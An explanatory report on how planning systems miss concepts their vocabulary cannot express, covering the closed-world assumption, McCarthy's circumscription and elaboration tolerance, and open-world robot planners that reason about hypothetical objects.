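# Unknown unknowns in planning systems, and how people can add the missing concepts

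## What a planner can represent and what it leaves out

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with planners, which are programs that choose sequences of actions. A planner takes a description of a starting situation, a goal and a list of available actions, and searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. Operators of the Hubble Space Telescope use planners to schedule its observations, and many robots use them to order their tasks. Every planner works within a vocabulary, a set of symbols for objects, properties, relations and actions that a person has usually written in advance. A danger that the vocabulary cannot express is an unknown unknown. The planner cannot predict it or plan around it unless someone or something extends the vocabulary.

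### A delivery robot in four predicates

The usual notation for planning problems goes back to a robot project at the Stanford Research Institute. *STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970) described a situation as a set of logical statements and an action as an operator that adds some statements and deletes others. Most planners today read a descendant of that notation, the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). *PDDL-ART* (2026), a paper on deriving planning models from demonstrations, still treats PDDL as the standard formalism.

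Take a robot that carries parcels from the mailroom of an office building to a lab. It can go through a corridor or take a longer way across a courtyard. The objects are the four places, the parcel, and four doors: d1 and d2 at the two ends of the corridor, d3 and d4 at the two ends of the courtyard. Four predicates, symbols for properties or relations that are true or false of objects, describe any situation:

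- `at(p)`: the robot is in place p
- `carrying(x)`: the robot has object x on board
- `joins(d, p, q)`: door d connects places p and q
- `open(d)`: door d is open

One operator is enough:

```
move(p, q, d)
  preconditions:  at(p), joins(d, p, q), open(d)
  add:            at(q)
  delete:         at(p)
```

The planner may apply an operator when the current state s contains all the operator's preconditions. The next state is (s \ Del) ∪ Add, which is s with the delete list removed and the add list added. Suppose the robot starts in the mailroom with the parcel on board and every door open, and the goal is `at(lab)` together with `carrying(parcel)`. Applying `move(mailroom, corridor, d1)` replaces `at(mailroom)` with `at(corridor)`. Applying `move(corridor, lab, d2)` then yields a state that contains the goal, so the two steps form a plan. The courtyard route also works, but it is longer,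 and the planner adds a 5-unit penalty for it.

`carrying(parcel)` remains true after both steps because `move` does not list it. Nilsson and Fikes deliberately chose a convention in which an operator lists only the relations it changes, and the planner assumes that everything else stays the same. This saves a great deal of deduction, but it also means that the planner's predictions leave out any effect the designer forgot.

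The planner works with the model state, a symbolic description of the world state, which is how things really are in the building. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (Quartey, 2026), a dissertation on robot planning, defines a function that maps the world state to the model state. Each predicate, applied to particular objects, is a yes-or-no test on the physical situation, and the model state is the set of tests that come out true. Grounding is how these tests are carried out in practice, for instance with a camera and a trained classifier that determine whether `open(d2)` holds. Many physical situations share one model state. In Quartey's example, "the book is on the table" stays true wherever on the table the book lies.

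### Facts, known unknowns and unknown unknowns

Suppose the starting description includes `open(d1)` but omits `open(d2)`. Most planners then treat d2 as shut and send the robot across the courtyard. They follow the closed-world assumption, the rule that whatever is not stated or derivable is false. This saves people from having to list every shut door in the building. But Quartey warns against confusing the rule with perception, because failing to detect a thing is no evidence that it is absent.

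If the robot's camera shows that door d2 is open, `open(d2)` is a known fact. If the camera cannot see that far, whether the door is open is a known unknown, because the model can express `open(d2)` but lacks its truth value. A designer can handle this by exempting the predicate from the closed-world assumption. *A Logic Programming Approach to Knowledge-State Planning* does this for an old puzzle in which someone must disarm a bomb by dunking it in a toilet, which may clog. The encoding lets a state contain neither "clogged" nor "not clogged", but the designer still had to declare a symbol for clogging before a state could leave its truth value unspecified.

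Next, suppose a pipe leaks flammable gas into the corridor, where a spark from the robot's motor could ignite it. No predicate mentions gas, so the model state on the morning of the leak is the same as on any other morning. Dropping the closed-world assumption would not help, because that assumption makes unstated sentences false, and "there is gas in the corridor" is not a sentence in this vocabulary. The gas is an unknown unknown, and the robot is unaware of it rather than uncertain about it. *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich, 2017) makes the same distinction between uncertain aspects of the world that a computer can reason about explicitly and aspects that its models do not capture.

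Donald Rumsfeld, then US Secretary of Defense, made the phrase "unknown unknowns" famous at a news briefing on Iraq in February 2002. American defence contractors and procurement officers had been using it since the 1960s, and some shortened it to "unk-unks".

### Why partial observability does not cover the gas

The basic model for planning under uncertainty is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward, which can be negative, for each step. A policy assigns an action to every state, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward. When an agent cannot see the state directly, a partially observable MDP (POMDP) adds a set of possible observations and the probability of each one in each state. The agent then keeps a belief, which is a probability distribution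 over the states, and updates it by Bayes' rule as observations come in.

This scheme works well for door d2. The belief might put 0.8 on "open" and 0.2 on "shut", and a look from nearby would settle it. The scheme can't represent uncertainty about the gas, because the belief covers only the listed states and none of them specifies whether gas is present. The gas therefore gets no probability, not even zero. Sharma, Medikeri and Zhang (2020) make this point in *Domain Concretization from Examples*, where they argue against treating missing concepts as a POMDP because a POMDP needs the complete state space from the start. When a feature is missing, the belief space and the observation function are missing too.

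Evidence alone does not fill the gap either. If the robot stalls halfway down the corridor, Bayes' rule can only shift probability among the listed states, perhaps towards "d2 is shut", which leaves the agent more confident of something false.

### The merged-states argument

Let f be the mapping from each world state to its model state. Let w be the building with gas in the corridor and w′ the same building without it. None of the four predicates tests for gas, so f(w) = f(w′). A policy π written in this vocabulary selects its action based on the model state, so π(f(w)) = π(f(w′)), and the action is the same in both cases. If the right action differs between w and w′, the policy errs in at least one of them.

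If a robot's model represents two buildings identically, better search or a faster computer won't help the robot tell them apart. Randomising its actions won't help either, because it will choose each action with the same probability in both buildings. Memory helps only if the robot's recorded histories differ. Sharma and colleagues give the example of a packing robot whose model lacks the predicate for "not fragile". It may stack one item on top of another whether or not the lower one can bear the weight.

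Suppose there is gas in the corridor on 1% of trips. Driving through the gas counts as 1,000 units of harm, taking the detour counts as 5, and driving through a clean corridor counts as 0.

| What the planner has | What it does | Average cost per trip |
|---|---|---|
| No symbol for gas | Always takes the corridor | 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 |
| A symbol and the 1% figure, but no sensor | Always detours | 5 |
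| A symbol and a reliable sensor | Detours only when there is gas | 0.01 × 5 = 0.05 |

The planner without the concept estimates the cost of the corridor as 0 and the courtyard as 5, so it takes the corridor. Its loss against the best possible behaviour is 9.95 per trip. Merging w and w′ accounts for 4.95 of this, because every policy that cannot tell them apart, randomised or not, costs at least 5. The remaining 5 comes from the wrong estimate for the corridor, which leads the planner to take the corridor on every trip when always taking the courtyard would cost less.

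In the setting Sharma and colleagues study, the robot errs towards optimism because a missing predicate disappears from the preconditions and effects of every operator, which leaves the robot's model with fewer constraints than the true one. The robot therefore never overestimates the cost of its best plan. This result assumes that the robot has every action in its list. A robot that lacks a symbol for an opportunity, such as a service lift, would err towards pessimism instead.

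A planner has to merge some states, or it would have too much detail to handle. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that if states are grouped by their optimal action in the solved full MDP, the best policy for the smaller model is still optimal in the full one. The planner can therefore ignore the colour of the corridor walls. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (2017) relaxes the condition and shows that the error stays bounded when the merged states give every action nearly the same value. For the delivery robot, the value of taking the corridor differs by 1,000 between the two merged states, so this kind of bound gives little assurance. A designer who has never thought of gas also can't use these results as a safety check, because comparing the values of w and w′ requires a model in which they are different states.

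Only a primitive predicate, one that carries information the old vocabulary lacks, can separate w from w′. A defined predicate is built out of existing ones, so its truth follows from the model state and is the same in w and w′. One example is `blocked(p, q)`, which the robot's designer might add to mean that no open door joins p and q. Nilsson and Fikes had another in their robot domain, where the program could derive from the boxes' positions that two boxes stand next to each other. Defined predicates can still make plans easier to find or operators easier to learn.

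Dietterich gives two reasons not to put everything in a planner's model from the beginning. First, nobody can list every condition on which an action's success depends. This is known as the qualification problem. Second, a complete model would be undesirable even if someone could write it. A learned model's error grows with its complexity and shrinks with the amount of training data, so a model of everything would need an enormous amount of data. Recent robotics work tends to take incompleteness as given. In *Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define the robot's model as a partial abstraction of an unknown true model that may contain additional objects, predicates and effects.

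### What the argument leaves open

The merged-states argument shows that a robot cannot act differently in situations that look identical in its vocabulary, but it could still act well on average. A cautious robot could take the courtyard every day and lower its average cost from 10 to 5, though it could not express a reason for doing so. Always detouring is better than always taking the corridor only if gas is present on more than 0.5% of trips (5 divided by 1,000), and the robot has no way to compute how often gas is present. At 0.1%, the corridor costs 1 on average, so detouring adds 4 units per trip. The robot's model also gives no basis for distrusting the corridor rather than the courtyard, which may have ice on it that the robot has no symbol for either. The conservative methods that Dietterich surveys, such as optimising against an adversary with a limited budget, are meant for known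 unknowns, which are errors in quantities the model already contains. For unmodelled aspects of the world, Dietterich lists other ideas, including detecting that a model is inadequate before acting on it, and expanding the model.

Surprises can sometimes show where caution is needed. A planner, as *PDDL-ART* describes it, returns a valid plan or reports that it found none. In the gas case it returns a plan, so the robot sets off without warning. A warning may come afterwards if the harm affects something the robot records. A robot that logged the cost of every trip would eventually find that the corridor averages 10, and would switch to the courtyard without acquiring a concept of gas. Each trip would then cost 5 instead of 0.05, and the robot's first encounter with gas would already have cost 1,000. That encounter might also take a long time to happen, since the chance of 100 trips in a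 row without any gas is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

The more the robot records, the more likely its data will contain some trace of a leak. The Future of Life Institute's *Safe Behavior in Open Worlds*, a short project abstract, states as a principle that AI systems should consider as many variables as possible to detect anomalies and unforeseen side effects of their actions. If the robot logged air readings, its records of the two mornings would differ even if no operator used those readings. For future research, Quartey proposes using such signals to repair the model. Repeated failure to find a workable grasp could prompt a robot to inspect the nearby geometry, and an unexpected effect could point to a property missing from an operator. Quartey's system for learning skills uses predicates and operators that people supplied, and the dissertation lists discovering either automatically as an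 open problem.

People are the remaining source of the missing concepts. A technician who smells gas has a richer vocabulary than the robot, one in which w and w′ are different states. The technician's behaviour can reveal the gap even if nobody speaks. Sharma and colleagues imagine a robot that delivers freshly printed 3D models and has no symbol for temperature. A human teacher applies coolant to a hot model and then hands it over. The robot records only that an object with no notable properties becomes wet and is then delivered. The coolant looks pointless because, in the robot's model, delivery alone reaches the goal. If the teacher is rational and does not waste effort, a plan that seems longer than necessary means that the robot's model lacks something. But when the teacher's plan is valid in the robot's model and costs the same as the robot's own, the demonstration does not reveal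 whether the model is complete.

The technician could also say that there is gas in the corridor. To use this information, the robot or its designer has to add a predicate `gas(p)`, connect it to a sensor or to people's reports, and make its absence a precondition of `move`. Under the closed-world assumption, a model state that does not mention `gas(corridor)` counts as a state without gas. Unless the designer exempts the new predicate from that assumption, the robot will treat the corridor as free of gas when a broken sensor reports nothing.

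## McCarthy's river crossing: why no list of conditions is complete

A symbol for gas would protect the delivery robot from gas, but not from other hazards, such as a wet corridor floor or a partly collapsed ceiling. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, worked on this problem from the 1950s to the 2000s. His usual example was a group of people who want to cross a river by boat.

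McCarthy observes in *Circumscription* (1980) that a person rowing across a river needs oars and rowlocks that are present, unbroken and of matching size. A designer could write these conditions into the preconditions of a `row` operator, then add others about leaks, ropes and the weather. Each addition makes the operator harder to apply, and anyone can still think of another. This is the qualification problem, which Dietterich gave as one reason why a planner's model cannot contain everything. Under the closed-world assumption, the planner does not have to prove that there is no leak, but the designer still has to think of leaks. The frame problem is how to state what an action leaves unchanged without listing every unaffected fact. The ramification problem is how to account for an action's indirect effects, such as the hats that cross the river on people's heads.

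### A puzzle and a stubborn listener

McCarthy uses a puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals want to cross a river, and their only boat holds two people. If the cannibals outnumber the missionaries on either bank, they eat the missionaries there. The goal is to get everyone across alive.

The computer scientist Saul Amarel encoded this puzzle as the numbers of missionaries, cannibals and boats on the starting bank. The start is 331 and the goal is 000. There are 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 combinations, some of them forbidden, and a short search finds a solution in eleven crossings. The encoding does not represent rivers, oars or leaks. It also calculates the number of missionaries on the far bank as three minus the number on the near bank, which is correct only if no missionary drowns or wanders off.

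McCarthy imagines giving the puzzle to someone who proposes walking half a mile upstream and crossing by a bridge. When the puzzler objects that the puzzle mentions no bridge, the listener answers that it doesn't rule one out either. If the puzzler excludes bridges, the listener suggests a helicopter, then a winged horse. When the puzzler gives the official solution, the listener objects that the boat may leak or have no oars, or that a sea monster may swallow it. McCarthy thinks it would be cheating to add to the puzzle that nothing can go wrong with the boat and that there is no other way across. The only wording that leaves no gaps might be Amarel's encoding written out in English.

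The encoding leaves out both the bridge, which is an opportunity, and the leak, which is an obstacle. Amarel's 32 states don't distinguish a sound boat from a leaking one, so by the merged-states argument no plan written in those states can treat them differently. Most people still solve the puzzle without ruling out sea monsters, because they assume a boat works unless they hear otherwise. McCarthy wanted to express that assumption in logic.

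### Minimising what is abnormal

McCarthy's method, circumscription, is a rule for conjecturing that the only things with a certain property are those that the known facts force to have it. In the 1980 paper the property is that of preventing an action. McCarthy (1985), in *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge*, uses a single predicate `ab`, short for "abnormal". Applied to a boat b, the method starts from facts like these:

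```
(1)  boat(x) ∧ ¬ab(x) → usable(x)
(2)  leaks(x) → ab(x)
(3)  lacks_oars(x) → ab(x)
(4)  boat(b)
```

Line (1) is the boat rule: a boat that is not abnormal is usable. Ordinary logic can't derive `usable(b)` from these lines, because none of them implies that b is normal. Circumscription supplies the missing step as follows.

1. Take all the models of the facts, meaning all the ways of making predicates true or false of objects that satisfy (1) to (4). In some of them b is abnormal, and in others it is not.
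2. Compare the models by their sets of abnormal objects. A model is minimal if no other model's set is a proper subset of its own.
3. Keep only the minimal models.
4. Conclude whatever is true in all of them.

The four lines have a model with no abnormal objects, so `ab(b)` is false in every minimal model. Rule (1) then makes `usable(b)` true, and the program can plan to use the boat.

McCarthy expresses the same minimisation as a formula. Let A(ab, q) stand for all the facts together, where q is the list of other predicates that may change during the comparison, here `usable`, `leaks` and `lacks_oars`:

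```
A(ab, q) ∧ ∀ab′ ∀q′ [ A(ab′, q′) ∧ ∀x (ab′(x) → ab(x))
                      → ∀x (ab(x) ↔ ab′(x)) ]
```

The formula means that the facts hold, and that any alternative `ab′` that also fits the facts and covers no object outside `ab` must be identical to `ab`. To use it, a program looks for a suitable `ab′`. Here, an `ab′` that is false of everything fits the facts, so `ab` must also be false of everything. The predicate `usable` must be allowed to change. If it were fixed, a model in which b was unusable could satisfy rule (1) only if b were abnormal, and the comparison could never remove that abnormality.

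Now someone reports a leak:

```
(5)  leaks(b)
```

Line (2) makes b abnormal in every model, so the smallest possible set of abnormal objects is {b}, and rule (1) no longer applies to b. Some minimal models make `usable(b)` true and others make it false, so the program withdraws its conclusion that the boat is usable. It cannot conclude that the boat is unusable without another rule, which might need its own exception for crews that bail out the water.

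In ordinary logic, adding premises never invalidates a proof, a property logicians call monotonicity. Circumscription is nonmonotonic because a new fact can enlarge the smallest possible set of exceptions, so that an earlier conclusion no longer follows.

The method is awkward in two ways. If `ab` applied to whole objects, a leaking boat would lose every other default about boats, such as the number of people it holds. McCarthy therefore applies `ab` to "aspects" of objects, and admits that their unintuitiveness is something of a blemish. Defaults can also conflict. Suppose Quakers are normally pacifists, Republicans are normally not, and Richard Nixon is both a Quaker and a Republican. Minimising abnormality then shows only that he is abnormal as one or the other, not whether he is a pacifist.

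### What an abnormality symbol does for a planner

Suppose the delivery robot's designer adds `¬ab(q)` to the preconditions of `move`, so that the robot enters a place only if nothing is abnormal there. On the morning of the gas leak, no fact in the model forces `ab(corridor)` to be true, so minimisation makes it false, as it does on a clean morning. The robot drives into the gas, and its average cost stays at 10 per trip.

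In one of McCarthy's examples, a program plans to move a block, and the facts list three things that can prevent the move: one of the objects is not a block, something is on top of one of them, or the block is too heavy. Circumscription then yields the conjecture that nothing else can prevent it. McCarthy writes that whether this is true depends on how good the program was at finding all the relevant statements. In a puzzle, the conjecture works as a rule of inference because, by convention, nothing unmentioned exists. A person at a real river would treat it as a hypothesis, and a cautious program could look for more facts before acting on its plan.

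Some readers suggested using probabilities instead, arguing that an unmentioned bridge is merely improbable. McCarthy's answer is close to the objection to POMDPs in the previous section. People settle on the normal reading of the puzzle before they think of bridges or sea monsters, so they have not yet defined the set of possibilities to which they could assign probabilities. Circumscription doesn't require such a set, and the old axioms can stay as they are when someone discovers a new kind of obstacle. But it can't be used to weigh evidence. A robot that relies on it would treat a corridor with gas on 1% of trips like one with gas on 0.001% of trips, and would ignore the 1,000 units of harm.

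The symbol does let people give a warning without naming the cause. A technician who smells something odd can assert `ab(corridor)`. If the technician does this on every morning with gas and no others, the robot detours only when it should, and its average cost falls from 10 to 0.05, the same as with a gas sensor.

The 1980 version allows a more precise warning, because it treats obstacles as objects. McCarthy challenges readers who dislike such objects to express "Besides leakiness, there is something else wrong with the boat" without them. With them the sentence is easy to write:

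```
∃z ( prevents(z, cross(b)) ∧ z ≠ leak )
```

A person can use this to tell a planner that its list of causes is incomplete. Any further obstacle then becomes a known unknown, although the planner's vocabulary still has no terms to describe it.

If the planner has only `ab(b)`, which states that something is wrong with the boat, it can do little except avoid the boat. To plan a repair, it needs an operator whose effects remove the particular fault. Plugging a hole removes `leaks(b)`, for example, and fetching oars removes `lacks_oars(b)`. Inspection is similarly limited, since a robot can look for water in the hull but has no general test for "something wrong". A designer could write a catch-all operator, `call_technician(x)`, that deletes `ab(x)`. The robot would then have a valid plan, but the technician would have to find the cause.

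### The Advice Taker and elaboration tolerance

The idea that a person should be able to extend a program's knowledge by telling it things is older than circumscription. In *Programs with Common Sense* (1959), McCarthy proposed the Advice Taker, a program that would hold its knowledge as logical sentences and decide what to do by deduction. A person would improve its behaviour "merely by making statements to it", with little or no knowledge of its inner workings. McCarthy contrasted this with Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which learned from experience by adjusting the weights of various factors in a position. Such learning produces only the kinds of change the programmer has anticipated. McCarthy thought that no scheme then in existence could discover an abstract principle of play, and argued that a program can learn something only if it can also be told it.

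The paper's example is a trip to the airport. From 17 premises about desks, cars, homes and counties, the Advice Taker was to deduce that the traveller should walk to the car. In the discussion printed with the paper, two decades before McCarthy imagined his stubborn listener, Yehoshua Bar-Hillel objected that a taxi might be cheaper, that the traveller might cancel the flight, and that the example ignored time. McCarthy replied that the example was meant for studying kinds of reasoning, and that adding complexity would be easy once the conceptual difficulties were solved. His later papers partly support Bar-Hillel. In the 1980 paper he recalled that the qualification problem arose immediately, and he was still working on ways to add complexity more than forty years after the exchange.

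McCarthy called the property he was looking for elaboration tolerance. *Notes on Elaboration Tolerance* (McCarthy, 1988) was a first attempt to treat it systematically. *Elaboration Tolerance* (McCarthy, 2003) defines it as the ability to accept changes to a representation of facts "without having to start all over". Someone has already decided which phenomena count in a scientific theory, but in everyday life any piece of information may turn out to matter, so a person must be able to bring in a new phenomenon by adding sentences to the old ones. McCarthy admits that this idea was only "distantly implicit" in 1959. His account of it is the earliest clear statement of the approach that most of the later systems in this report share, in which a person supplies the missing concept and the old model remains usable.

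The 2003 paper tests the idea on about twenty variants of the river puzzle. In one of them there is an oar on each bank. One person can cross with one oar, but two people need two. McCarthy's crossing rule is already hedged with an abnormality condition. Slightly simplified, it reads:

```
¬Ab(Aspect1(group, b1, b2, s)) →
    people on b1 after the crossing = people on b1 in s, minus group
```

Here s is the situation before the crossing, and b1 and b2 are the banks. The oars need one more rule, besides the facts about where they are and an action for putting one in the boat:

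```
size of group > number of oars in the boat in s
    → Ab(Aspect1(group, b1, b2, s))
```

The new rule adds the concept "oar" to the theory without changing the crossing rule. In the new solution, a cannibal first rows across alone to fetch the second oar, and from there the original plan works. In Amarel's encoding, the same change would require new components for the position of each oar and a new definition of every move.

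Other variants are harder to add.

| What the person wants to add | What has to change in the theory |
|---|---|
| Only one missionary and one cannibal can row | A new predicate, `Rower`, and a few sentences |
| There is a bridge | A few sentences; the boat can stay |
| There are four missionaries and four cannibals | Someone must replace the number 3, since "there are four" contradicts "there are three" |
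| Three missionaries alone with a cannibal can convert him | "Missionary" must become a property that varies with the situation |

McCarthy calls changes that depend on knowing the exact form of an old sentence "brain surgery". The conversion example alters the language itself, not just a number. If the designer had made missionaries and cannibals two fixed types of object, no added sentence could turn one into the other.

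A sentence can also produce the right answer without supplying the missing concept. In another variant of the puzzle, one of the missionaries is Jesus, who can walk on water. A person could add a sentence saying that any group able to cross can still cross if Jesus joins it. This solves the puzzle, but McCarthy thinks it looks like a cheat because it doesn't mention walking on water. A planner with only that sentence could not infer that Jesus might also walk over to fetch an oar.

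People who add a fact do not need to foresee what follows from it. McCarthy first wrote that four missionaries and four cannibals can cross in a boat that holds three, but that five of each cannot. Joohyung Lee later showed that five of each can. A planner can work out such consequences by search once someone has stated the change.

McCarthy did not reach the goal of a logic as tolerant as English combined with ordinary background knowledge. He writes that he does not know how to formalise the puzzle so that it accepts even most of the variants. For example, the oar rule requires as many oars as passengers, so if someone later enlarges the boat to hold three, the third passenger will need a third oar. *Elaboration Tolerance Through Object-Orientation* (2004) used 19 of the variants as test cases for a different logic of action.

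### Which new symbols add information

Adding a word to a vocabulary does not always let a planner tell more situations apart. A defined predicate, such as `blocked` in the office example, never separates two world states that the old vocabulary merges. Its truth is a function g of the model state f(w), where w is the world state, so if f(w) = f(w′), then g(f(w)) = g(f(w′)). This holds even if the definition uses other defined predicates, because the designer can replace each of them with its own definition until only old predicates remain.

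Pasula, Zettlemoyer and Kaelbling (2007), in *Learning Symbolic Models of Stochastic Domains*, give good examples of defined predicates. Their program learns the effects of actions in a simulated world where an unreliable gripper stacks blocks on a table. Starting from `on` and `table`, they define most of the usual vocabulary:

```
clear(X)    := there is no Y with on(Y, X)
above(X, Y) := a chain of on-links leads from X down to Y
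height(X)   := the number of Y with above(X, Y)
```

Although `height` is a function that returns a number, the same argument applies to it. If block a sits on block b and b sits on the table, the `on` facts are enough to work out that a has height 2 and b has height 1. The learned rules therefore predict changes only in the primitive predicates, and the program computes the rest.

Suppose block a stands alone on the table in two worlds. In the first it is made of wood, and in the second of thin glass that will shatter under another block. The `on` facts are the same in both worlds, so `clear(a)` is true and `height(a)` is 1 in both, and no further definition built from `on` will distinguish them. If a person adds a primitive predicate `fragile`, true of a only in the second world, the planner can have a rule against stacking on fragile blocks. With n blocks, `fragile` splits each old model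 state into as many as 2ⁿ new ones, or 1,024 for ten blocks.

Without `fragile`, a program that learns from experience would average over the two kinds of block. If one block in ten were glass, it might learn that stacking succeeds with probability 0.9 and apply that figure to every block. It could then avoid stacking when a breakage would be serious, but it could not choose a wooden block over a glass one. Adding a primitive predicate may not help. A predicate for a block's colour carries new information, but it distinguishes glass blocks from wooden ones only if colour correlates with material.

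Defined predicates are still useful because they make models shorter. One of Pasula and colleagues' rules for picking up a block applies when the block beneath it has a height below 10. Without `height`, a designer would need nine rules, one for each height from 1 to 9, and the longest would need a chain of nine `on` facts. Shorter models should also need less data. If 90 examples fall evenly across the nine heights, each of the nine rules has 10 examples for estimating its probabilities, while the single rule has all 90.

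Pasula and colleagues build this trade-off into the score that their program maximises:

```
score = log-likelihood of the examples
        − α × (number of conditions and effects in the rules)
        − α′ × (number of defined concepts in use)
```

The program proposes new definitions by combining existing predicates, and it keeps those that appear in the best rules. For example, it can form "the top block of the stack that contains X", which is useful because a gripper that reaches for a buried block usually grabs the top one. Each new definition must improve the predictions or shorten the rules enough to outweigh a penalty for adding it. The penalty is needed because a rich language of definitions makes it easy to invent one that fits only a single training example.

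Defined predicates can also change what a program conjectures. McCarthy notes that `on`, `above`, or heights and positions can each describe the same arrangement of blocks, and that the results of circumscription depend on the choice. He compares this to choosing a coordinate system in physics.

The abnormality symbol can belong to either class. In the boat example, minimisation makes `ab(x)` true exactly when x leaks or lacks oars, so `ab` is equivalent to a defined predicate and distinguishes no cases that `leaks` and `lacks_oars` don't already distinguish. When the technician asserts `ab(corridor)` because of a smell, the symbol adds information that the robot's model lacked, and it distinguishes the morning with gas from the morning without it. If the technician says "gas" instead, and someone adds that word with a rule that open windows clear gas, the robot can also plan to air the corridor.

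## A person mentions an object the robot has never seen

Giving a robot the concept of gas takes a new predicate, a sensor and a new precondition, but a person's remark often requires a much smaller change. Suppose the delivery robot's designer has given it a type `medical_kit`, a predicate `in(x, p)` for an object's location, and operators for fetching things and handing them over. Someone says, "Bring the medical kit in the far room." The robot's database lists no medical kit, so its model needs a symbol for this one, but no new types, predicates or operators. Between 2010 and 2019, several groups of roboticists built planners that could handle such requests.

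### Why the command has no plan

A classical planner starts from a list of objects and works out every fact its predicates can form from them. With one parcel on the list, `carrying(x)` yields one possible fact, `carrying(parcel)`. The planner expands the goal "someone has delivered a medical kit" into "kit 1 is delivered, or kit 2 is delivered", and so on for each kit on the list. If the list has no kits, the expansion has no alternatives. An "or" with no alternatives is false in every state, so the planner reports that no plan exists.

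Besides the closed-world assumption, planners usually assume that the listed objects are the only ones that exist. Exempting `in` from the closed-world assumption would not help, because the robot can leave `in(kit1, far_room)` undecided only if it already has the symbol `kit1`. First-order logic can express the missing information without any new symbols, as "there is an x such that x is a medical kit and x is in the far room", but a planner that stores only facts about named objects cannot store that sentence.

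Jiang, Walker and colleagues (2019) argue in *Open-World Reasoning for Service Robots* that building a complete database for a home or office in advance would be cumbersome, and that the database would probably fail in practice. But a missing object is much easier to notice than the gas leak, because the command contains a noun that matches a type in the model and no object in the database. With the gas leak, the planner returned a plan and the robot started carrying it out.

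### Goals about people nobody has found yet

In search and rescue, a robot has to find people whose number and whereabouts nobody knows. Talamadupula, Benton and colleagues (2010), in *Planning for Human-Robot Teaming in Open Worlds*, introduced the open-world quantified goal for this setting. With such a goal, a person specifies what kind of object the robot may come across, where to look for it and what to do on finding one. Slightly simplified, the goal for wounded people looks like this:

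```
for every zone z, sense a person h
    closure condition:   looked_for(h, z)
    expected facts:      wounded(h), in(h, z)
    goal:                reported(h, z)      (soft, worth 100)
```

A soft goal is one that the planner may skip. The planner looks for the plan with the highest total reward after subtracting the cost of the actions.

To plan for the goal, the program creates a placeholder person for each zone and plans as if looking there will reveal someone wounded. An ordinary planner can then produce a plan to enter the zone, look around and report the placeholder. If the sensors detect a real person, the robot adds that person to its list of objects and replans. If they detect nobody, the closure condition still becomes true, so the planner treats the zone as fully known and drops the goal there.

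The planner doesn't account for the probability that a zone contains anyone. Suppose the reward for finding a wounded person is 100 and searching a room subtracts 30. The planner calculates a gain of 100 − 30 = 70 and sends the robot in. If only one room in five has a wounded person in it, the average result is 0.2 × 100 − 30 = −10. A commander who thinks a room is probably empty can express this only indirectly, for example by lowering the reward.

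The 2010 format requires someone to write the goal in the planner's notation. *Architectural Mechanisms for Handling Human Instructions for Open-World Mixed-Initiative Team Tasks* (Talamadupula, Briggs and colleagues, 2017) builds on the same line of research to let a person give instructions about unspecified objects while the robot is already working.

### From "bring me the fruit" to an apple

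Jiang and colleagues create the placeholder from the command. Their robot's knowledge base contains concepts (general kinds, such as "apple" or "table") and instances (particular things, such as the dining table). In their demonstration, a person says, "Bring me the fruit from the kitchen." The robot turns this sentence into a plan as follows.

1. The knowledge base lists more specific concepts under "fruit", so the robot asks which fruit the person means. The answer gives the task `bring_me(object="apple", location="kitchen")`.
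2. The robot knows of no apple. The program creates a new instance, here called h1, and links it to two concepts, "apple" and "hypothetical".
3. A template for fetching tasks adds the hypothesis `can_be_placed(h1, kitchen)`.
4. The template also sets the goal, `is_delivered(apple, operator)`, where the operator is the person who gave the command. The goal names the concept rather than h1, so any apple will satisfy it.
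5. A general rule states that an object that can be in a room can be on any surface in that room. The planner infers that h1 could be on the cupboard, the table or the bar.

The robot still cannot plan to pick up h1, because `pick_up` requires the object to be on a particular surface, and the robot has only the hypothesis that it could be. Jiang and colleagues bridge this gap with what they call a realizer action, which stands for finding the object:

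```
perceive_surface(x, s)
  preconditions:  facing(s), not scanned(s), can_be_placed(x, s)
  effects:        scanned(s), is_placed(x, s)
```

In the planner's model, scanning the cupboard makes it true that the apple is there, so an ordinary closed-world planner can now find a complete plan: go to the cupboard, scan it, pick up h1, go to the couch, find the person and hand over h1.

The effect `is_placed(h1, cupboard)` never comes true, because the camera detects real objects and h1 is not one. After each action the robot checks whether the rest of its plan would still reach the goal, and after a scan this check always fails. The robot then makes a new plan from what it has observed. In the demonstration there was no apple on the cupboard, so the new plan still used h1 and sent the robot to the table. There the robot detected a real apple and added it to its knowledge base, and the next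 plan used that apple in place of h1.

Jiang and colleagues explain that simply replacing h1 with the real apple in the old plan can fail, because a real object may be in a condition that the hypothesis did not include. For example, a bottle may turn out to be open, and the robot would then have to close it before picking it up.

If the robot scans all three surfaces and detects no apple, it cannot make another plan. It then applies a diagnostic rule that a hypothetical object cannot be on a surface the robot has scanned without detecting anything of that kind. Applying this rule to the whole kitchen contradicts the hypothesis from the command, and the robot tells the person so. Because people usually know more than the robot, the program looks for the diagnosis that keeps as many of their hypotheses as possible.

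The rule treats a failure to detect something as proof that it is absent, which is the confusion Quartey warns against. If the detector misses one apple in ten, the robot will wrongly contradict about one in ten people who ask for an apple that is there. That mistake is minor with fruit, but it would be much more serious if the person had mentioned a leaking gas cylinder and the robot dismissed the warning after one look.

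Jiang and colleagues demonstrated the method on a Toyota Human Support Robot, a wheeled household robot with one arm. They also used the system in the 2018 RoboCup@Home competition, where robots carry out spoken commands in a mock home, and installed it on a different robot in an office. Three other teams told the researchers that their own competition systems used pre-specified action sequences instead of a symbolic planner. Jiang and colleagues describe one command under varying conditions and give no success rate, so their results show that the method can run on a real robot, but not how reliable it is.

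### Letting the planner choose what to find out

In these approaches, a person indicates what might exist. Dominik Off and Jianwei Zhang at the University of Hamburg gave more of this work to the planner in *Open-Ended Domain Model for Continual Forward Search HTN Planning*. They used a hierarchical task network (HTN) planner, which breaks a task into smaller ones by following recipes called methods. Each method has preconditions, and an ordinary HTN planner ignores a method if it cannot derive them from its facts. Off and Zhang's planner also considers methods that would become usable if it learned something more.

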